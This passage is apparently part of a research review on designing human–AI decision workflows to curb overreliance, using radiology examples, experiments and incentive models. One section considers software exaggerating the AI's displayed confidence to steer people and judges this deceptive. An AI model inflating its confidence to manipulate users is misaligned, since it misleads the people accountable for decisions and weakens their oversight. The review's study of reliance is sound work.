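Leaving aside any change in effort, someone who weighed evidence perfectly couldn't lose on average by seeing an AI's prediction, because she could always ignore it. The wildlife participants did lose, and *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) offers one explanation. In its model, the benefit of advice is the value of the information it adds to what the person already knows, minus the harm from misusing the advice. People misuse it by treating the AI's answer as independent of their own evidence when both draw on the same facts.

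Suppose a patient starts with even odds of having a disease. A shadow on the scan multiplies the odds by four, and the patient's medical history divides them by six. The radiologist should arrive at odds of 4 to 6, which is a 40% chance of disease, and report no disease. The AI has seen only the scan, so it reports an 80% chance because of the same shadow. If the radiologist treats this as new evidence, she counts the shadow twice and multiplies the odds by four again. She gets 16 to 6, or 73%, and reports disease. In cases like this, she will now be wrong 60% of the time instead of 40%.

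Amin and colleagues find three patterns, depending on how much of the AI's information the person already has:

- **Low overlap:** Even a weak AI helps. As it improves, it eventually does better alone than with a person.
- **Intermediate overlap:** A weak AI makes people worse, so it is best to withhold it. A better AI helps them, and a better one still should decide alone.
- **High overlap:** Assistance is never the best choice. People should decide alone until the AI is good enough to replace them.

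The intermediate pattern is a problem for weakening an AI, because making a helpful adviser less accurate could make it harmful. The model assumes that people never learn to allow for the overlap. If they did, working with the AI would remain the best choice for longer.

The radiologist could correct for double-counting if she knew what the AI's answer was based on, but showing her may not be enough. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge used-car prices with an AI that combined an assessment of the car's photos with an assessment of its specifications. They chose cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed. People who could see that the assessments agreed followed the AI more, whether or not it was right, but seeing a disagreement didn't change their decisions. Mishra and colleagues suggest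 showing the separate assessments only when they conflict, with a note on what the conflict means for the AI's reliability. This would avoid the false reassurance, but the note would have to affect people's decisions, since seeing the conflict alone didn't.

### Giving advice only when it is likely to help

The rules so far depend on how sure the AI is. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, also take account of the person. In their REV-AI method (short for "reliable and value-maximizing"), an expert decides first, and the software then works out whether contradicting her is worth the trouble:

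1. The radiologist records her answer and how confident she is.
2. The software estimates *q*, the probability that the opposite answer is right.
3. It estimates *a*, the probability that she would accept a contradiction, from her confidence and the confidence it would display.
4. It compares the expected loss with and without the advice, and shows the advice only if that lowers the loss.

A wrong decision counts as a loss of 1, and *c* is the loss from the time she spends on a contradiction. If the software withholds its advice, she keeps her answer and the expected loss is *q*. If it shows the advice, she accepts it with probability *a* and is then wrong with probability 1 − *q*, or rejects it and is then wrong with probability *q*. The expected loss is then *a*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *a*)*q* + *c*. Showing the advice therefore gives a lower expected loss whenever *a*(2*q* − 1) is greater than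 *c*.

The table shows some examples in which ten contradictions cost as much as one wrong decision, so *c* is 0.1.

| Chance the advice is right | Chance she accepts it | Expected benefit, *a*(2*q* − 1) | Show it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50% | 0.45 | Yes |
| 70% | 40% | 0.16 | Yes |
| 55% | 90% | 0.09 | No |
| 95% | 10% | 0.09 | No |

The last row is troubling. The radiologist is almost certainly wrong by the AI's estimate, but the software withholds the advice because she probably wouldn't follow it. A hospital can prevent this by weighting errors differently. If a missed cancer counts as 20 times as bad as a false alarm and she has called the scan clear, the benefit in that row rises to about 1.9, and the software shows the advice.

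The software has to learn *a* for each expert from a trial period in which her decisions have no consequences. A person's confidence seems to help predict whether she will accept advice. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 people worked on a reasoning task with an AI that sometimes disagreed with them. They switched to its answer 82% of the time when they were least confident in their own and 36% when they were most confident.

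Wolczynski and colleagues tested REV-AI on real datasets but simulated how experts would respond to the advice. In these simulations it added more value than other advisers, including ordinary ones trained only for accuracy, which sometimes left experts worse off than having no AI. Real experts might respond differently, especially to silence. In the formula, silence has no effect on the radiologist, but she could easily take it as agreement. That would be a mistake whenever the software's answer differed from hers and was withheld. The version they tested also estimates *q* from the recorded facts of the case alone, without using her answer, which may reflect something that the data don't include.

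Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, tested simpler rules on real people. Participants judged whether two photos showed the same person, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. Few experiments have used such an accurate adviser. In one condition, people answered first and saw the AI's prediction only if it contradicted them. They followed its advice less than people who saw it from the start, but were about as accurate overall. The rule reduced overreliance but led people to reject more correct advice. With an AI this accurate, overreliance has to fall by more than 12 points to offset each one-point rise in underreliance.

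Kokje and colleagues also tested advice on request. People followed the AI's verdict more often when they asked for it than when it appeared automatically. They followed the AI less when they asked for a rating of how similar the faces were. Neither version changed overall accuracy.

### Evidence without a verdict

Another option is for the AI to withhold its conclusion and show the relevant evidence. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) argues that cognitive forcing still centers on the machine's recommendation, because people get an explanation of that one answer and nothing useful about the alternatives. Under an approach called "evaluative AI", the software would offer evidence for and against each possibility without recommending one. For a mammogram, it might point out features that suggest cancer and others that suggest a harmless cyst.

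In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people each saw eight claims, each with an AI's verdict, its stated certainty and two source documents that they could open. They chose whether to use the verdict or call for more research. People most often named the documents as the most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong. They used the documents less if they also had a written explanation.

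The AI's verdict was always visible, so the experiment can't show how people would do without it. In pilot sessions, people who were asked only to judge whether claims were true often concentrated on the documents and ignored the AI. The team then changed the task and added a time limit to make people pay attention to its verdict. A fact-checker with enough time may therefore be content to work from evidence. But the software still has to choose that evidence, and a list with five points for a cancer diagnosis and one against is close to a verdict.

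de Jong and colleagues' partial explanations, which reduced overreliance less than full ones did, work the other way round, because they hide part of the reasoning but not the answer. de Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, adds that people worked through the missing part when they felt able to reason for themselves and otherwise relied on the AI's suggestion. The design therefore did least for people on the problems they found hardest, where they were also least able to notice a mistake. Hiding the answer and showing the reasoning would at least leave them nothing to copy.

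de Jong also argues that withholding may help a novice learn but merely annoy an expert who can already judge the advice. A system could adapt to each person, but it would have to assess their competence, which gives professionals less control over how they work.

### Learning from data what to show

Software can learn which display suits which person and case, as Buçinca and colleagues' program did for exercise prescriptions. Their method, offline reinforcement learning, learns from existing records instead of experimenting on people while it learns. The records show who saw which display, for which case, and whether they decided correctly. From these, the method estimates which display would work best in each situation. Reinforcement learning can also count later results, so a display that slightly lowers accuracy today could still be the best choice if it helps people do better on future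 cases.

A program trained for one goal may suit a hospital badly when the hospital's priorities change. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to avoid retraining. The method learns to predict what will happen under each option, and chooses one only after someone has specified how much each drawback matters. For each case, it decides whether to ask a person, what to show them, and how to combine their answer with the AI's. "Impressionable" in the title means that people's answers depend on what they see.

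Suppose that the system predicts these error rates for one scan:

| Option | Predicted error | Total loss if asking costs 0.02 | Total loss if asking costs 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the AI's answer | 12% | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Ask the radiologist, hide the AI's answer | 9% | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Ask the radiologist, show the AI's confidence | 7% | 0.09 | 0.15 |

On a quiet day, the system shows her the AI's confidence. On a busy day, when her time is more valuable, it uses the AI's answer without asking her, even though the AI's predictions are the same. Gao and colleagues prove that this approach can come close to the best policy in a chosen set if the records contain enough examples of each option. To collect those examples, a hospital might have to randomly vary what the system shows, much as it might randomly withhold advice to sustain effort.

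The method did as well as or better than the alternatives tested on simulated responses fitted to real interactions, recorded decisions by radiologists using AI, and house-price predictions. The tests didn't measure how professionals would react to a display that changes from case to case, or to a formula that may override their answer.

REV-AI and the omnimechanism both penalize the use of a person's time, so they will use as little of it as accuracy allows. This works against engagement. A hospital that wanted its radiologists to keep practising would have to include the value of that practice in the formula.

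### May the software exaggerate its confidence?

When a system chooses displays for their effect on people, the most effective display may be a false one. Gao and colleagues include altered confidence scores among the displays their system could use, and cite an experiment in which Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) changed people's judgments by manipulating the AI's displayed confidence. If radiologists reject too much good advice, showing "95%" for answers that are right 80% of the time might make their decisions more accurate.

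Exaggerating the AI's confidence would also make its mistakes more persuasive. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), people adopted 70% of an overconfident AI's suggestions, compared with 57% of a well-calibrated one's. Misuse, a measure of overreliance, was 41% with the overconfident AI and 28% with the well-calibrated one. Only about a quarter of people recognised that the AI was overconfident, so a hospital could probably exaggerate for some time without its staff noticing. This would deceive the people the hospital holds responsible, as secretly weakening the AI would.

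REV-AI also accounts for how convincing its advice will be, but the confidence it shows is the actual success rate, on past cases, of the rule behind the advice. It influences people by choosing which accurate information to show them. The wildlife participants knew that the AI could defer, and the notice still helped them, whereas an exaggerated confidence figure may stop working once people learn that it is exaggerated.

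## Do these designs work when the AI writes whole answers and drafts?

A radiologist can record "malignant" in a few seconds before she sees the AI's label. But if the AI drafts her whole report, deciding first could mean writing her own report too. If writing one takes her ten minutes and checking the AI's draft takes three, doing both takes thirteen, so she would finish sooner without the AI. She could instead record only her main findings before she reads the draft, much as the physicians in the diagnosis trial wrote short structured answers.

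Reviewing a draft also differs from choosing between two labels. A draft can be wrong in only one sentence, and the mistake may come from a decision the AI made before writing, such as which of the patient's earlier scans to compare. The radiologist can also keep part of the draft, so "followed" and "rejected" don't cover every response to advice. Welzel and Vincent (2026) point out that much of the research on overreliance has used two-way choices and overlooked open-ended tasks.

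Fluent text can make a wrong answer more convincing. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 95 people, about half of them trained tutors, to judge whether tutors had praised students effectively. The participants had help from GPT-4, which was right 80% of the time. On the cases that GPT-4 misjudged, people were wrong 53% of the time without its help, 71% when they saw its verdict, and 77% when they also saw its written reasons. The reasons added four or five seconds per case and didn't significantly improve overall accuracy. Highlighted phrases took about as long to read as the reasons but didn't significantly increase overreliance.

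### Starting without the chatbot

Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, tested what happens when people have to start writing without a chatbot. They gave 393 people documents of varying trustworthiness about a civic problem and asked them to write an essay justifying a decision. People had either 10 or 30 minutes, and could use a chatbot for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none.

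When people had 30 minutes to write an essay, those who started without the chatbot wrote better essays and remembered more of the documents than those who had it from the start. With only 10 minutes, having the chatbot from the start led to better essays. This is probably because 10 minutes is too short to read everything, so a quick summary helps, while 30 minutes is long enough for people to work out the arguments themselves.

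The extra 20 minutes greatly improved the essays of people who started alone but made little difference for those who had the chatbot from the start. People probably wouldn't notice this effect in themselves, because all the groups rated their own critical thinking about the same.

The people who started alone included those who never got the chatbot, so the benefit seems to come from the time spent working alone rather than from getting help late. Zhi and colleagues also describe an earlier creative writing experiment in which people had more original ideas if they could use a language model only in the second half of the task than if they could use it throughout.

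A rule that everyone must start without the AI could therefore backfire when time is short. A hospital might reasonably ask radiologists to think through a difficult case before they open the AI's draft, but a radiologist with ten minutes left to clear a backlog might write worse reports if she had to do the same.

### Reading the evidence before the AI's summary

An easier way to let people think first is to show them the evidence before the AI's summary of it. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested this with 278 people and four Amazon products, including a camera and a dog leash. Participants read a product description, then an AI summary of customer reviews and four actual reviews, in either order. They rated the product on a five-point scale after each step. The team edited the summaries so that each product had a positive one and a negative one.

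According to the team's statistical model, the summary moved people's opinions about 0.9 points in its direction when they read it before the reviews and about 0.4 points when they read it after. The reviews had about the same influence whether people read them before or after the summary. Negative summaries had the largest effect, shifting opinions by about 1.5 points when they came first.

People often didn't realise how much the summary had affected them. In about 28% of cases, they ranked the reviews as more helpful even though the summary had moved them more. Telling people to be sceptical of AI might not help much, because these people already said they preferred the reviews.

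The experiment measured influence, not accuracy, since there was no correct opinion of the dog leash. A real summary may draw on thousands of reviews, so trusting four of them over it could be a mistake. But the summary usually appears at the top, and Wang and colleagues cite evidence that people who see an AI summary in their search results are less likely to click on the links below it. Many may therefore never reach the evidence that could change their minds.

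### When writing an answer first didn't help

*Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* tested three forcing steps against hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model presents as fact. In the experiment, 34 employees of a large company answered colleagues' questions about matters such as parental leave and travel expenses, using a company document and an AI's suggested reply. Each person answered eight questions, and the AI's reply was false for four of them.

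Each participant had one of three steps, which appeared on half of their questions:

- **Formulate:** They wrote their own reply before they saw the AI's.
- **Read first:** They saw the document before the rest of the task.
- **Highlight:** The software marked the passages in the document that were most similar to the AI's reply.

Raters scored the final replies for accuracy, completeness and faithfulness to the document. The average score was 5.8 out of 6 when the AI's reply was correct and 4.3 when it was false. None of the steps significantly narrowed this gap.

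There may have been little overreliance for the steps to prevent. People used the AI's text in 92% of replies when it was correct but only 13% when it was false. Even if every reply that used false text had scored zero, the average would have fallen by only 0.8 points, about half the actual gap. The questions the AI got wrong were probably harder for people too.

Some participants kept their correct answer and added the AI's false one to it, an error that isn't possible when people choose between two labels. In one reply, a participant told an employee that they could use the company credit card for a personal hotel booking, and then that they should use their own card. Another participant first wrote that they didn't have the information, then saw the AI's reply and submitted a version of its false claim. Answering first gives people something to compare with the AI's text, but the software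 may also need to prompt them to decide which of the two is right.

The forcing step may also have affected how people answered questions without it. On those questions, people in the formulate group used the AI's text in 61% of replies, compared with 42% in the highlight group. The researchers suggest that people were making up for the effort they had spent on other questions. With so few people, the difference could be chance (p = 0.09). If it is real, it weakens the researchers' proposal to use forcing only when the AI is unsure, because people would again face the step on only some tasks and might then check the AI's confident answers less carefully.

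### Asking questions about the AI's plan

When an AI takes on a longer task, it often shows a plan of its steps first. A reviewer can check six steps faster than a long draft, and a mistake in the plan will usually carry over into the draft. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether questions about the plan would help people catch such mistakes.

In their online experiment, 214 people reviewed AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying up the minutes of a council meeting. Three of the plans had a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps, and their drafts had the same flaws. Participants read the plan and draft, rated how ready both were to use, answered any questions, then rated both again and wrote feedback. The team counted it as overreliance when a participant's feedback accepted flawed work.

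One group answered assumption questions, picking a step in the plan and saying what the AI must have assumed about the project to include it. A second group answered what-if questions, picking the most critical step and saying what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both kinds, and a control group answered neither.

| Questions | People | Work misjudged, adjusted |
|---|---|---|
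| None | 60 | 52% |
| Assumptions | 45 | 33% |
| What-if | 50 | 58% |
| Both | 59 | 42% |

The last column covers both kinds of misjudgment, missing a real flaw and seeing one that wasn't there. The paper's appendix labels these figures as accuracy, but they fit its main results only if they are error rates.

Considered on its own, overreliance was lowest with assumption questions and highest with what-if questions. The difference was statistically significant, and the reported effect size implies a gap of up to about 20 percentage points. Neither group's overreliance differed significantly from that of people who answered no questions, so the experiment does not show that asking assumption questions is better than asking none.

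The questions didn't make the work feel much harder. Overall workload ratings didn't differ significantly between the four groups (p = 0.39). People rated assumption questions as the least mentally demanding, and significantly less demanding than the two kinds of question used together.

Ghosh and colleagues think assumption questions worked best because every step of a plan already contains assumptions, which people can compare with the task. In a separate set of 12 interviews, one participant skimmed a draft and didn't know where to begin checking it. When asked about assumptions, they noticed that the AI had assumed access to information that wasn't in the source material. What-if questions are harder because people have to imagine a change and trace its effects through the later steps. Someone can also describe what would happen if step four failed without asking whether step four belongs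 in the plan.

A simpler possible explanation is that the assumption questions gave people extra information about the plan, which helped them more than the type of thinking did. GPT-4o wrote the answer options for those questions and was told to state what each step took for granted and add one false alternative. The what-if questions used a standard template.

The group that answered both kinds of question didn't overrely on the AI significantly less than any other group. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that the combination divided people's attention too much. Participants still rated the combination most helpful.

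The paper also concludes that people found what-if questions more helpful than assumption questions, but the evidence for this is weak. The two groups' helpfulness ratings didn't differ significantly, and six of the 12 interviewees preferred assumption questions while four preferred what-if questions. Those who liked what-if questions often said the questions made them think more deeply. That feeling isn't a reliable sign that people are catching mistakes, so an employer should test such questions with planted errors before choosing them based on user feedback.

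### Giving hints instead of the answer

A chatbot can also explain how to reach an answer without stating it. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared this with two other changes to a chatbot's advice. They gave 400 people two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam, and two photos of jars whose contents they had to count by eye. Everyone answered, saw advice from GPT-4o, and then answered again. The advice on the logic questions was right half the time.

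The table shows how often people switched to the advice on the logic questions when it conflicted with their first answer.

| Form of advice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Answer with explanation | 66% | 56% |
| Same, with a reminder to verify it | 71% | 44% |
| Same, with uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| Explanation that only implied the answer | 58% | 37% |

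Answering first gave people limited protection against a well-written argument for the wrong answer. With ordinary advice, they switched to the wrong answer more than half the time, although many of their first answers were also wrong.

Highlighting and implied answers reduced overreliance, but people also seemed to follow good advice less. Only the plain reminder significantly improved the balance between rejecting bad advice and following good advice, and it didn't do so on the jar task. None of the changes significantly affected accuracy. People's confidence was also a poor guide to whether they had been right to follow or reject the advice. On the logic questions, it rose more after wrong choices than after right ones.

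For the jars, the implied answer left out the last step of the calculation, so people had to work out the AI's estimate themselves. Relative to the time they took on their first answer, they spent nearly twice as long on the advice as people who saw the estimate. The share who moved their answer at all towards good advice fell from 91% to 67%, and the share who moved towards bad advice fell from 85% to 57%. Bo and colleagues suggest that some people didn't think the calculation was worth the effort.

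OpenAI, Anthropic and Google applied a similar idea to education in 2025, when each introduced a chatbot mode for students that asks guiding questions and offers hints before it gives an answer. Students can leave these modes and ask for the answer, so the design depends on students choosing to use it. *Who Does What?* (Chappidi, Singh and Krauze, 2026) notes that other chatbot services let users choose a role for the AI, such as teacher or editor, but that companies generally offer such modes without any evaluation of their effects.

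Some experiments support the principle behind study modes. Zhi and colleagues describe one in which students did better on a maths test if they had tried practice problems before seeing a language model's explanation. Ghosh and colleagues cite a comparison of ways to keep beginners engaged with AI-written code, in which the most effective method led learners through the reasoning step by step before revealing the full program. The extra work serves a student's goal of learning, but a programmer with a deadline may just want code that runs.

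### Do the results apply to an AI that is rarely wrong?

Half of the AI's answers were wrong in the hallucination experiment and on Bo and colleagues' logic questions. Three of the five plans in Ghosh and colleagues' experiment were flawed. The models were also old by late 2026, and newer ones make far fewer mistakes, which changes the value of making people more cautious.

The figures from the logic questions give a rough idea of how much. People got 36% of these questions right on their own. If they had reacted in the same way to an adviser that was right 95% of the time, and if its mistakes were unrelated to theirs, their final accuracy would be as follows:

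| Form of advice | Adviser right 50% of the time | Adviser right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Answer with explanation | 47% | 75% |
| With a reminder | 51% | 78% |
| With highlighting | 46% | 67% |
| Answer only implied | 48% | 71% |

With the poor adviser, highlighting and implied answers make almost no difference. With the good one, results are eight and four points lower, respectively, because people reject more correct answers. People would probably trust a better adviser more than these participants did, and the estimates rest on differences in how much people used good advice, which could be due to chance. The reminder does best in both columns, but it may not keep working. Bo and colleagues caution that people learn to ignore a warning that appears every time. With the better adviser, the reminder would be unnecessary 19 times out of 20.

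Long documents are a partial exception, because even a very accurate AI has many chances to make a mistake in them. Suppose an AI drafts a radiology report containing 20 statements, each with a 99% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, about 18% of such reports will contain at least one. A plan with planted flaws is more like this report than a reply that is false from beginning to end. The radiologist can correct part of the draft, so a design that helps her find the one wrong statement can be useful even if she keeps the other 19.

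The essay experiment depends least on how often the AI is wrong, because Zhi and colleagues didn't plant any mistakes. People with 30 minutes still did worse when they had early access to the chatbot. A better chatbot might write such good essays that early access would raise their scores. But they might still remember less of the documents, which would make it harder to defend the decision if someone questioned it.

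## If the AI's answer is coming anyway, why would people think first?

A decide-first workflow can make a radiologist record an answer without making her think about it. She can click "benign" without studying the scan, wait for the AI's reading, and copy it. A forced wait has the same weakness, because she can spend it checking her messages.

Whether thinking is worth her while depends on five quantities:

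- *a* is the AI's accuracy.
- *t* is joint accuracy if she thinks about the case and also uses the AI's answer.
- *h* is her own accuracy if she thinks.
- *g* is her own accuracy if she doesn't.
- *c* is the cost of thinking, as a share of the reward for a correct decision.

Suppose the reward, whether money or the satisfaction of getting the case right, depends only on the final answer. She can expect *t* − *c* if she thinks and *a* if she copies the AI, so thinking is worthwhile only when *t* − *a* is at least *c*. Her unaided accuracy doesn't matter, because the reward doesn't depend on her first answer. The condition is also the same whether her answer or the AI's comes first, so on this argument a decide-first workflow only adds a click.

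### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose the AI is right 95% of the time. If a radiologist thinks about each case, she catches 40% of the AI's mistakes and never overrules it when it is right, so their joint accuracy is 97%. She dislikes the effort of thinking as much as losing five percentage points of accuracy. Without the AI, she would think, because that would raise her accuracy from 50%, which she would get by guessing between two answers, to 85%. With the AI, thinking would add only two points, so she accepts its answer and joint accuracy is 95%, the same as under automation.

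An AI-first workflow that shows the AI's confidence could do slightly better. Suppose that, as in an earlier example, the AI makes two mistakes on the 90 scans it is confident about and three on the ten it is unsure about. Thinking about one of the ten raises her chance of being right by 12 points, which is worth the effort, compared with less than one point for one of the 90. If she studies only the ten, joint accuracy rises to 96.2%. The fact-checkers in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues did roughly this, spending less time on statements when the AI was confident. In a decide-first workflow, she doesn't know which scans the AI is unsure about when she gives her first answer.

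Now suppose that the hospital wants her to think about every scan. It has at least three options:

- **Weaken the AI.** Thinking pays once the AI is wrong at least 12.5% of the time, because she catches 40% of those mistakes, which is worth five points.
- **Withhold advice at random.** She has to start each case without knowing whether the AI's answer will appear. If the hospital withholds it with probability *w*, thinking gains her *w*(*h* − *g*) + (1 − *w*)(*t* − *a*). This reaches 0.05 when *w* is 1 in 11.
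- **Score first answers.** The AI's answer always appears, but a share of her reward depends on what she recorded before she saw it. The formula is the same, with that share in place of *w*, so the share also has to be 1/11.

The table shows the resulting joint accuracy, and repeats the calculation for an AI that is right 99% of the time.

| Policy | Best AI is 95% accurate | Best AI is 99% accurate |
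|---|---|---|
| Pay for the final answer only | 95% (nobody thinks) | 99% (nobody thinks) |
| Weaken the AI to 87.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| Withhold advice at random | 95.9% (1 case in 11) | 97.5% (13% of cases) |
| Score first answers | 97% (1/11 of the reward) | 99.4% (13% of the reward) |

Weakening the AI restores her effort but leaves joint accuracy below what the original AI would have achieved alone. Weakening the AI makes sense in this example only if the best available AI is between 87.5% and 92.5% accurate. That range corresponds to the dip in Dell'Acqua's model, where people have stopped checking but the AI still makes many mistakes.

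Random withholding costs less, but the radiologist is right on only 85% of the cases where the advice is withheld. Once the AI is more than about 96.5% accurate, the accuracy lost on those cases outweighs the gain from the mistakes she catches on the others. Scoring her first answers avoids this loss because she still gets the advice on every case.

A hospital can score answers only if it eventually learns the truth, which for a mammogram may take a biopsy or years of follow-up. It also has to stop people from consulting another AI before they answer. Scoring first answers would also lower the radiologist's expected reward, after accounting for her effort, from 95% of a full reward to about 91%, so the hospital might have to add a flat payment to make up the difference.

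The hospital shouldn't necessarily want this effort. The radiologist puts in five points' worth of effort to gain two points of accuracy, which is not worthwhile if her reward reflects the full value of a correct reading. The hospital could justify making her think because a missed tumour harms the patient much more than it harms her, or because it wants her to keep her skills.

The effort she saves may also be useful elsewhere. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models workers who divide a limited amount of effort among projects. When the AI improves, they spend less effort on each project and complete more of them. Their total output rises as long as they judge the AI's ability correctly. If they overrate it, they withdraw too much effort, and a better AI can reduce total output. Qi and Wang suggest correcting workers' beliefs about the AI, which a hospital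 could do without changing the AI or the order of answers.

### What if people overrule good advice?

The illustration makes a demanding assumption, that people who think first never overrule the AI when it is right. A radiologist who is right on 85 of 100 scans by herself, including two of the AI's five mistakes, must be wrong on 12 of the 95 scans that the AI reads correctly, so she will disagree with the AI 14 times. To reach 97%, she has to accept the AI's answer in the 12 cases where it is right and keep her own in the two where it is wrong. If she also keeps her own answer in two of the 12, she does no better than the AI alone.

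The table shows joint accuracy if she thinks about every case but wrongly overrules some of the AI's correct answers.

| Correct AI answers she overrules | 95% AI | 99% AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.0% | 99.4% |
| 1% | 96.1% | 98.4% |
| 2% | 95.1% | 97.4% |
| 4% | 93.2% | 95.4% |

Thinking lowers accuracy once she overrules more than 2.1% of the AI's correct answers with the 95% AI, or more than 0.4% with the 99% AI.

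People in the face-matching experiment by Kokje and colleagues exceeded both limits. They saw advice only if it contradicted their first answer, which was wrong in 10.6% of the cases where the AI was right. They kept that wrong answer 41% of the time, so they overruled about 4.3% of the AI's correct answers. They resisted bad advice better than the illustrative radiologist, catching about 62% of the AI's mistakes. These rates imply a joint accuracy of about 93.2%, slightly above the AI's 92.5%. If the AI were 95% accurate, the same rates would give a joint accuracy of 94%, and people would do better to copy the AI.

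This makes scoring first answers riskier than it looked, because the policy could make people think and still lower accuracy. Weakening the AI doesn't avoid the problem. If the radiologist wrongly overrules 2% of correct answers, the hospital has to reduce the AI's accuracy to 83% before thinking is worth the effort. Joint accuracy is then only 88%, whereas scoring first answers with the original AI would give 95.1%.

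### Paying people to check an AI that is rarely wrong

A hospital could instead keep paying for final answers but pay more. In the illustration, the reward would have to be 2.5 times as large to make thinking worthwhile with the 95% AI, 12.5 times as large with the 99% AI, and 125 times as large with an AI that is right 99.9% of the time.

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton School, call this the human-AI contracting paradox. The rarer the AI's mistakes, the more an organisation has to pay people to keep looking for them. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary of their research, lists three ways a rational employer might respond, even though people and AI would do best together: delay adopting the better AI, rely on the AI entirely, or prefer a less reliable one that keeps people engaged. Their work also points to a less drastic option, using AI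 that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. People can then save their effort for the weak spots, as the radiologist did with her ten unsure scans.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general result. In their model, the AI is wrong with probability *p*, and a person who makes effort *e* catches a mistake with probability *q*(*e*), so the final answer is right with probability 1 − *p*(1 − *q*(*e*)). As *p* shrinks, effort makes less difference to this probability. If pay is proportional to accuracy, the payment needed to sustain a given effort grows at least as fast as 1/*p*. More complicated rules, such as a bonus for reaching a target, might slow the growth but can't stop it. Random spot checks don't solve the problem either, because an answer copied from a very accurate AI will nearly always pass.

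The proof covers payments that depend on whether the submitted answers are correct. In a decide-first workflow, the employer can also pay for the person's first answer, which couldn't have been copied from the AI. The reward for thinking about that answer doesn't shrink as the AI improves. In the illustration, no more than one-seventh of the reward has to depend on first answers, however accurate the AI becomes.

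Yin and colleagues propose a different remedy, sentinel auditing. The employer shows a wrong AI answer on a small, random share of tasks whose correct answers it already knows, and pays a bonus to anyone who gets them right. People know how often this happens but not on which tasks. In the radiologist's case, the hospital could plant a wrong answer on two of every 100 scans. With the 95% AI, a bonus of about four times the normal reward would then be enough to make her think. With the 99% AI, the bonus would need to be about six times the normal reward, whereas paying for accuracy alone would require a 12.5-fold increase on every scan.

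Sentinel auditing resembles weakening the AI because it plants extra mistakes for people to find. But these mistakes can be planted on old scans whose diagnosis is settled, so no patient's care depends on them. They have to look like the AI's real mistakes, or people will learn to spot them without checking anything else. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing the AI's past mistakes that people later corrected.

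The team has not yet tested the remedy on real workers, only on survey and protein data with simulated people who responded to pay as the model predicts. The model also assumes that people never overrule the AI when it is right. Real radiologists who know that the hospital plants mistakes may start to doubt correct answers too, and the table above shows that even a little of this doubt would cancel the benefit.

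### What happened when people earned a bonus for solving tasks themselves

*When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026) tested a more direct approach, a bonus for not using the AI's answer. Its model is close to the one above. A person who accepts the AI's answer saves the effort *λ* of working it out. If a correct decision earns *γ* and a wrong one loses *β*, accepting is rational whenever the AI's chance of being right is at least the person's own chance minus *λ*/(*γ* + *β*). People may therefore accept advice that is worse than their own judgment, even if they know exactly how good both are.

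In the experiment, 180 people had five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted images into 16 categories. They saw each image together with the AI's answer and its confidence, then chose either to accept the answer or to solve the task themselves. The team randomly assigned them to one of three payment schemes, each worth at most £1.80:

- **Standard:** 6p for every correct answer.
- **Bonus on every image:** 3p for a correct answer, plus 3p if the person had chosen to solve it.
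- **Targeted bonus:** 3p for a correct answer, plus 6p for solving it, but only on images where the AI's confidence was low.

| | Standard | Bonus on every image | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer | 51% | 13% | 20% |
| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | 17% | 45% | 32% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |
| Overall accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people usually beat the AI | 50% | 48% | 57% |

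Both bonuses greatly reduced the share of answers that people accepted outright, but much of that drop did not come from people solving the task themselves. With a bonus on every image, people often chose to solve the task and then submitted the answer the AI had just shown them. Some will have reached the same answer independently, but others admitted in their comments that they copied it for the money.

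The targeted bonus seemed to direct effort to the right images, but the evidence that it improved decisions is weak. Holstein and colleagues report the one-point rise in accuracy as highly significant, though it is less than a tenth of a standard deviation. With 60 people in each group, an ordinary comparison of averages couldn't distinguish a difference that small from chance. People with the targeted bonus also worked more slowly. Multiplying accuracy by the number of images completed gives about 15.4 correct answers per person, compared with 16.3 under standard pay.

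People were able to copy the AI's answer because it was already on the screen. If they had recorded their own answer first, the team could have paid the bonus for that answer, and there would have been nothing to copy. In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2021) asked participants questions such as which city a photo showed, and paid a bonus based on their judgments both before and after advice. The study shows that paying for first answers is practical in a laboratory, but not that it increases effort, since everyone had the same kind of bonus.

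In one experiment from *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, putting money at stake without changing the workflow restored only a small part of the caution that AI advice had removed. Without advice, people declined to answer 35% of the time when no money was at stake and 39% of the time when it was. With advice, they declined 1% and 7% of the time.

### Why people might think anyway

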